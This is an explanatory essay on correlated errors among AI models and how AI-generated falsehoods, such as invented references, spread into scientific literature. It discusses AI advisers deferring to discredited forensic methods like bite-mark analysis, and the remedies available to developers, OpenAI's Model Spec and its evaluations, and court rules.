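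effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

At that correlation, the effective number could never exceed 1.8, no matter how many such models one added. When two models that are each right 92 percent of the time agree, a user's confidence should rise to about 95 percent, compared with 99 percent if the models' errors were independent.

Choosing a second model from another family helps surprisingly little. The chance that two models are both wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, as well as on the correlation:

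chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 percent, both will be wrong 0.5 percent of the time if their errors are independent, about 2.5 percent at a correlation of 0.3, and 5 percent at most. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured error rates and correlations in 15 open models by reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when the judgments were read another way. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore help more than choosing a less similar one.

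Larger panels have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine models on a panel were wrong about the same 51 of roughly 1,000 test items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges.

People also share errors, so models should be compared with them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation between models is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research that used different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

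*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that each of 130 graduate science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested. This is less encouraging than it looks, because each question has four options, and 52 models guessing at random would almost never all miss the same one. On open-ended mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely, there was no correct answer from any model on about 5 percent of the problems. Even when some model is right, a user would need to know which one to believe.

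The unanimous mistakes themselves are more informative than their number. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the questions on which four models agreed on a wrong answer and found four real cases among 198. All four came from a shared convention or assumption. In one, every model made the same mistake about a rotating object's acceleration and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. In another, the models had apparently given the right quantity in the wrong units, which makes it a weaker example. The rate is low, but whole forensic fields also went wrong because of shared assumptions.

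### From one model's answer to the next model's training text

A shared error can also grow, because models learn from text that people wrote with the help of earlier models:

1. A model learns a false claim from its training text, or invents one.
2. People who consult the model put the claim into reports, papers and web pages.
3. Other writers repeat it, and it now seems to have several sources.
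4. Developers train later models on these documents, or an adviser finds them by searching, and the claim is more common than it was the first time.

Later rulings that relied on the bite-mark case *People v. Marx* cited it by name, so a reader could trace thirty of them back to evidence from one wound. A sentence copied from a chatbot usually doesn't name its source. Ten papers could repeat the same model's mistake without citing one another, and an adviser that checked their references would wrongly count them as independent.

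The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how an error in published papers can enter language models and perhaps return in new papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two articles from the 1950s. Digitising software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. When the researchers gave GPT-3 snippets of the original articles, it consistently completed them with the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced it. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers. Nobody has shown how many of those papers got it from a model, so the spread from models to new papers is an inference.

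A deliberate test came closer to showing the whole loop. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, told Feltman that she had invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted it in blog posts and at least two preprints, one of which stated that the entire paper was made up. Chatbots began to suggest the condition to users who described the symptoms and had ruled out more likely causes. A peer-reviewed paper then cited it as an emerging condition, and she said the chatbots treated it as more real afterward. The interview includes no measurements of this last step and doesn't separate what the models had learned in training from what they found online.

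Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, measured one stage under controlled conditions. Four models wrote short news articles from a mixture of true and false accounts. In one version, the articles from each round became source material for the next. The other version used outside material of the same length instead. By the last round, recirculation had raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points compared with outside material, but had lowered the share endorsing it by 8.3 points. These are small effects, about seven or eight articles out of 96. The pattern is still interesting because a writer who reports that "some experts consider bite marks unique" passes the whole claim on to the next writer without endorsing it.

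Liu never retrained the models, so the experiment covers only the reuse of articles as source material. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, cites 2024 work in which repeated training on generated text made models worse under some conditions. Neither result shows how quickly a particular false claim would spread through real training data.

### What invented references show

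The best evidence on how much AI-made error has entered the literature concerns references to works that don't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases of titles. Some references had always failed to match because of misprints and obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27 percent of references in a large archive of biomedical journal articles and 1.9 percent in an archive of social science working papers. They estimate that the four collections they studied had 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued.

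Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, so removing a handful of fraudulent papers would not solve the problem. Peer review didn't catch most of the invented references. When the researchers followed 2,241 preprints to publication, 85 percent of the unmatched references remained in the published versions.

A separate audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers found the same trend at a much lower level. Maxim Topaz, who led it, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the rate had risen from about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' biomedical figure is equivalent to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. The figures probably differ because Topaz's team looked for individual fabrications it could confirm, whereas Zhao's inferred a total from a statistical excess. Both audits support a steep rise,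 but neither level is settled. Topaz also reported that 98.4 percent of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted, and that review articles had a rate about 57 percent higher than other papers. Reviews matter more than most papers because clinical guideline writers rely on them.

Anyone can check in a minute whether a cited paper exists, but that doesn't establish whether its method is sound. Raymond Rawson's study of wax bites exists, as do the textbooks and rulings that endorsed bite mark comparison, so that literature could pass Zhao and colleagues' test almost perfectly. The audits show that AI-made errors get past authors, reviewers and editors, but not that models have entrenched a false method in any field, or even that the papers with invented references reached wrong conclusions.

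The test would also miss the invented references that had spread furthest. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing it. That was a reasonable way to avoid labeling obscure but genuine works as fake, but it means that an invented title passes once enough papers have cited it. They did find a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only as citations.

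### Fewer critics, or better ones?

Weak forensic methods lost credibility largely because people outside the profession examined them. A field needs only a few such critics. Suppose 1,000 outsiders come across a doubtful method and each has an independent 1 percent chance of investigating it. On average ten will, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If all 1,000 first ask the same adviser whether their doubts are worth pursuing, and there is a 1 percent chance that it encourages them all, the average is still ten, but the chance that nobody investigates rises to 99 percent.

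The example is extreme, since stubborn people ignore advice, but it shows why critics are vulnerable to a shared adviser, especially one that learned from the literature they need to doubt. The vegetative microscopy episode had a critic who doubted the literature. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* quotes the critic, Magazinov, ridiculing the publisher Elsevier's defence of the phrase. Elsevier later issued a correction.

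An AI adviser could also help critics find errors. A defence lawyer in 1985 would have had to find and pay a statistician to learn what was wrong with Rawson's calculation, but a current model can explain the error to anyone who supplies the paper and asks how the numbers were calculated.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what people ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that AI assistance made programmers' coding conventions more uniform, while their problem-solving strategies stayed varied. It warns that this could change if people let the model choose the approach because they believe its judgment is better. Some of the evidence comes from programming contests, which can reward originality, so courts may see less variety. A lawyer who asks a model to test each premise of a forensic method still controls the approach, but one who asks whether the method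 is accepted leaves the approach to the model, and many lawyers who ask that question will get much the same answer.

A shared adviser could also make criticism easier to bury. *The Human Guarantee* suggests that an organisation with a financial interest could generate masses of misleading papers, which would look like agreement and take far longer to rebut than to write. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI advisers have made outside critics rarer or more effective.

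### Correcting a model in one place

The strongest defence of relying on one system is that people can inspect and repair it. Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that faults such as discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome comes from a single algorithm. They add that human decision-makers also share biases, so replacing them with a common algorithm may reduce independence less than it seems. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that warned about monoculture.

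Hedden and Raghavan also simulated a hiring market with 1,000 candidates. A single system that averaged many independent assessments chose better candidates than separate firms with one assessment each, and both did better than a single system with one assessment. So an adviser that everyone uses can still draw on many sources of information. But averaging worked because the simulated assessments had independent errors, and it would not correct a false premise shared by a hundred textbooks.

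They think competition also limits the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that shared advice poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. Forensic science offers much weaker rewards for finding what everyone else missed. A lawyer who exposes a bad method helps one client, perhaps after decades, and harms the method's practitioners.

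Central correction could be a very large advantage of AI advisers. The FBI had to read hair testimony one transcript at a time, and courts are still reviewing bite mark convictions individually. If several things go right, a developer that corrects a model's answer about hair comparison could change what millions of people read the next day.

Errors in a shared model are easier to find in one respect, because a tester can ask it the same question a thousand times with small changes, which no one could do with a forensic dentist. But the tester needs to know the right answer, and for an untested method nobody does. Shared errors also remove the disagreements that might have prompted someone to look. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial solution, which is to ask two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept "bite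 marks can identify a person" and reject the opposite, the check finds no error, even if both are wrong.

The developer then has to be able to change the model's false belief without damaging true ones. Snoswell and colleagues point out that deleting every document that mentions vegetative electron microscopy would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense. Correcting a belief about a forensic method is harder, because the developer has to lower the model's confidence in one kind of match without changing its confidence in a sound DNA match.

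The correction must also reach everyone who runs a model with the error. Several companies' models may share a mistake because they learned from the same text, but each company has to fix its own model. People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using the old version for years.

Even a perfect update changes only future answers. If 1,000 lawyers a month received the same bad advice for a year and a half, 18,000 answers would already be in case files, and some clients might have pleaded guilty because of them. Reaching the people affected requires records of who asked what and which version of the model replied. Many users will have good reasons not to want an AI company to keep such records. Even good records may not be enough, as the FBI's first letters about bullet lead analysis showed.

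Finally, a correction to a widely used model can introduce a new error for all its users at once. If a developer responds to the forensic scandals by making its model more suspicious of all expert testimony, everyone who consults it the next day will get advice that is too distrustful of reliable experts.

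## What can developers, courts and users do about it?

Developers can give an adviser the results of independent tests of a method, courts can demand those results, and users can ask for them. If nobody has measured the method's error rate, none of these steps will supply it, and the best an adviser can do is tell the user that the method is untested. OpenAI's published rules for its models don't clearly include that instruction.

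### Changes developers could make

A developer can attach an independent review to the prompt whenever a user asks about a method the review covers. This changes answers, since the AI juror almost never convicted after reading PCAST's report. But a bad review would probably change them just as much. GPT-5.1 gave wrong answers about physics after it was given ten fringe papers and told to trust them. Attaching the forensic dentists' 2018 editorial would probably have made a developer's model less accurate about bite marks.

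Reviews also go out of date. If a model had only PCAST's 2016 report, its answer to a lawyer would list only one suitable study of firearms comparison and omit the larger ones published since. Many methods have no independent review. For those, it would be better for the developer to attach a sentence saying so, because the model falls back on the textbooks if nothing is attached.

In tests, models relying on memory missed most retracted papers. Connecting them to retraction and guideline databases should help and should be fairly cheap, but the databases have to stay current. A clean result can also mislead, because a paper can pass the check even if its method is unreliable, as papers on bite-mark analysis would. An adviser should therefore report a clean result as a fact about the paper, never as support for the method.

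Developers could also train a model to state separately what a field accepts and what researchers have tested. For bite marks in 1990, the first part would have listed court rulings, a certifying board and official guidelines, while the second would have been nearly empty, so the user could have seen how little had been tested. Raters could judge such answers without knowing dentistry, because they would only have to check whether each study in the second part compared examiners' conclusions with known correct answers.

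Nobody appears to have tried this format on a discredited method, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In the puzzles about withdrawn evidence, models were far more likely to keep a conclusion that still held if they first wrote a brief explanation. But telling models to grade the evidence in medical studies did not fix their overconfidence. The format could also fail if a model listed Raymond Rawson's wax bites as a test of the method, or learned to write "not properly tested" about everything.

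To catch a model that doubts everything, a developer needs a test that includes sound methods. The hindcast is the strict version of this test. More simply, the developer can ask a current model the same question about ten discredited methods and ten sound ones, and report a separate score for each group. A model that distrusted everything would score 100 percent on the discredited methods and 0 percent on the sound ones. Its average would be 50 percent, about the same as a model that guessed.

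The weakness of the simpler check is that current models have read about the scandals, so they can pass by remembering them. Developers may also train their models on the list once it is public. They could keep some of the methods secret, and include a few that went untested for decades and then did fairly well, as fingerprint comparison did. (Removing the authority direction from a model's activations is a cruder remedy, since it could weaken deference to sound fields too.)

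### OpenAI's rules on sources and uncertainty

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that users and developers can override, but only with explicit instructions.

Several rules in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* affect how a model should treat expert literature. The table applies them to an AI adviser asked about bite marks in 1990.

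| Rule | Likely effect in 1990 |
|---|---|
| For factual questions, use evidence-based information from reliable sources | Favours the textbooks and journals that endorsed the method |
| Give views attention in proportion to their "acceptance and evidential support" | Unclear, because acceptance was high and evidence was poor |
| Express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does | Calls for a warning, if the model has noticed the missing tests |
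| Don't deliberately withhold facts that would materially change the user's understanding | Calls for a mention of Ron Fearnhead's false match, if the model knows of it |
| Don't put numbers on uncertainty unless asked | Leaves out the likelihood ratio |

Weighing acceptance together with evidence works well when the two agree, as they do on the shape of the Earth, one of OpenAI's examples. When they conflict, the most relevant guidance favours evidence. Models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, and they may explain that a practice has no evidence behind it. This guidance would be enough for a model that had already identified the problem with bite-mark analysis, but it gives a model little reason to look for such problems.

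OpenAI's 2025 rules on objectivity, honesty, uncertainty and factual errors don't cover official sources that contain honest mistakes. In one of OpenAI's examples, an attacker has altered a company's internal wiki to tell staff to turn off two-factor authentication. The model should notice that this contradicts normal security practice and ask the user before acting. Bite mark comparison would have passed the same check, because the textbooks agreed with normal practice in forensic dentistry.

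Another example comes closer, probably by accident. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer, from a web search, is about 6.97 million in January 2025, a figure derived from United Nations data. OpenAI rejects the 2022 national census figure of 6.11 million as probably out of date. But the approved figure is 14 percent higher, far too much growth for three years at most. The two official sources evidently disagree about how many people there were, so at least one is wrong. A better answer would give both figures and mention the conflict.

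OpenAI also lists causes of uncertainty, such as outdated information and the limits of the model's knowledge. The list doesn't include a field's confidence in methods it hasn't tested. The closest thing is a suggested phrase, "If my sources are correct", which a model would use only if it had reason to doubt them.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. An August update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This might help a lawyer whose question assumes that bite marks can identify people. In October the company reorganised the text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows,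 does and is uncertain about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, writes that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, a rule that addresses sycophancy but not deference to a textbook.

Neither summary mentions official sources that are wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the gap probably remains. The value of care could even widen it slightly, because it includes following relevant professional norms, and a model might treat a profession's beliefs as norms.

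Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A question about bite mark evidence would be a good one to add. OpenAI could show an acceptable answer that distinguishes whether experts accept the method from whether it has been tested, a bad answer that cites only the expert consensus, and another bad answer that doubts DNA evidence just as much as bite marks.

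Even a perfect rule would not protect every user, because the 2025 text lets a developer instruct a model to argue for one side, and the user may not know. OpenAI promises not to compromise objectivity this way in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover a lawyer using a research tool made by a forensic services company, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception.

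### What OpenAI's evaluations measure

OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec with 596 short conversations that cover 225 of its clauses. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain that GPT-5 Thinking rates each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A reply counts as compliant if its median rating is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent.

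These scores measure how well replies follow the written rules, so they can't show problems the rules leave out. Most of the conversations are also simple, everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The model that did the grading also got the highest score, which is a little awkward, but its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 replies and could easily be chance.

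For expert literature, the grader poses a bigger risk. If it was trained on the same textbooks as the model it is grading, it may approve the same mistake. OpenAI already partly addresses this by supplying a short marking guide, checked by a researcher, with each conversation. Suppose the guide for a bite mark question required the reply to state whether anyone has measured how often dentists match the wrong person. The grader could then catch an answer that omitted this, even if it would otherwise accept bite mark matching as reliable.

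### Rules for experts and machines in court

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony in US federal courts to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of those methods. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes how many courts had left the jury to weigh these requirements. A 2023 amendment therefore wrote the standard of proof into the rule. The side offering an expert must now persuade the judge, before the jury hears the testimony, that it more likely than not meets every requirement. Under the amendment's official note, judges should also obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible.

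This is an improvement on leaving everything to the jury, but "more likely than not" is a low standard. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 51 percent chance that a method works and a 49 percent chance that it is no better than a coin toss. The judge could admit the testimony, yet by the earlier calculation a match would multiply the odds by only about 3. Jurors may reasonably assume that a method the judge let in is much better than that. Judges can also still cite earlier rulings as grounds for finding a method reliable, and the federal rule doesn't bind the state courts, which hear most criminal cases.

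Rule 702 may not apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by holding such output to the same requirements. The committee (2026) reports that the draft drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 it revised the draft but declined to recommend it. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that in June the body above the committee sent the rule back for further study. Lexvisio (2026) reports that the committee scheduled a small conference with technical experts for October 15. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect.

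The main dispute is over what should count as proof that an AI system is reliable. Under the revised draft, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. A judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters argued instead that unbiased validation tests could be enough without an expert. The history of bite-mark evidence supports them, because many dentists explained the method in court but almost nobody reported how often it failed. The draft still requires reliable methods, so a judge could insist on test results as well as an explanation.

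Neither rule would cover most uses of an AI adviser, because both concern evidence that a party presents in court. If a defence lawyer privately asks an adviser whether to challenge a bite mark match, and drops the challenge because the adviser calls the method reliable, no judge will examine that advice.

### Reopening old convictions and old answers

Since 2013, article 11.073 of the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure has let prisoners ask for relief if relevant scientific evidence was not available at the trial or contradicts evidence that the prosecution relied on. The prisoner has to show that, with the new evidence, the jury would probably not have convicted. The court also considers whether the field's knowledge, the expert's own knowledge or the method itself has changed since the trial.

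A law like Texas's article 11.073 could have helped Charles McCrory, whom an Alabama jury convicted in 1985. Robert Roberson's lawyers relied on the Texas law when they won a halt to his execution in 2025. But the law leaves it to the prisoner to learn that the science has changed, find experts who will testify to the change, and show that it would have affected the verdict.

An equivalent duty for AI advisers would put some of that work on the company that gave the advice. The European Union's AI Act already includes parts of such a duty. Its rules for high-risk systems, which include some that police and courts use, require automatic logs, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents. Afroze, in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, points out that *Daubert* has no counterpart to this, because an American judge examines a method only when someone challenges it in a particular case.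 When Afroze wrote in May 2026, negotiators were still discussing whether to defer some of the Act's duties to 2027. The rules also may not cover a general chatbot that a defence lawyer consults, because it may not count as high-risk. And nobody can report an incident until someone recognises it, which could take decades if the bad advice concerns an accepted method.

A duty to revisit past advice would need at least:

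- a record of the question, the answer, the model version and any documents the model retrieved
- an agreed trigger, such as an independent review that finds a method unreliable
- a way to find the answers that depended on that method
- a notice that tells the user what has changed and whether the old conclusion still stands

A developer could automate much of the search by putting old questions to a newer model and flagging any answer that changed substantially. If the old model multiplied the odds by 100 for a match and the new one multiplies them by 3, a person should look at the case. Small changes should not trigger a notice, because models' answers vary by chance and users would soon ignore the warnings. The search would miss any error that the newer model shares.

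Developers could avoid the privacy problem of keeping everyone's conversations by copying car recalls, in which the manufacturer announces the affected models and owners check their own cars. The adviser would give each user a small file listing the claims the answer relied on, and the developer would publish a list of withdrawn claims. Software on the user's computer could compare the two without revealing the user's identity to the company. This works only for people who keep the file, which McCrory would have had to do for 41 years.

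Developers would also need some legal protection when they report their own errors promptly. A company that expected a lawsuit after every correction would have a good reason not to look for mistakes.

### An answer for the lawyer

The defence lawyer wanted to know whether a dentist's bite mark match was strong evidence. A good adviser could reply:

> No. On its own, the match is weak evidence that your client bit the victim. American courts have often admitted bite mark comparisons, but nobody has shown in suitable tests that forensic dentists can make them accurately. A 2016 report by PCAST, a group of White House science advisers, found that the available studies typically had false match rates above one in ten. At that rate, a match is at most ten times as likely if your client made the mark as if someone else did. I'd guess two or three times. A 2023 review by the US standards institute,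 NIST, found that skin distorts bite marks and that examiners may disagree about whether an injury is a bite at all. Forensic dentists dispute parts of that review and say they no longer identify one person as the source. Their board's 2018 guidelines don't approve the word "match", so you could ask this dentist why the testimony goes further. I'd also check whether anyone swabbed the wound for saliva, because a clear DNA result from one person would be much stronger evidence, whether it helps or hurts your client. I don't know the rest of the case, so I can't tell you how likely your client is to be guilty. I suggest reading both reports before you rely on them in court.

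An adviser that followed OpenAI's default of not giving numbers would leave out the guess of two or three unless the lawyer asked for it. Including the guess is useful here because "weak evidence" is vague.

A user can put three questions to any adviser about a method, preferably before revealing which answer would be welcome:

1. **When researchers knew the right answers, how often did people who used this method get it wrong?** A good reply names a study and gives the number of errors and the number of attempts, or admits that nobody has counted. Court rulings, certificates and years of experience don't answer the question.
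2. **What has to be true for the method to work, and who has tested each part?** For bite marks, this would have separated the many studies of how much teeth differ from the much thinner evidence on skin and on examiners.
3. **What would you say about a method that is known to work?** DNA from one person is a good comparison in forensic science, and a well-tested vaccine would do in medicine. If the adviser is just as doubtful about that, its doubts about the first method mean very little.

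An adviser can still invent a study or misread a real one, so the user should open at least one of the studies it cites and check how the researchers knew the right answers. If those answers came from a conviction, a confession or another expert's opinion, the study mostly measured whether people agreed with one another.
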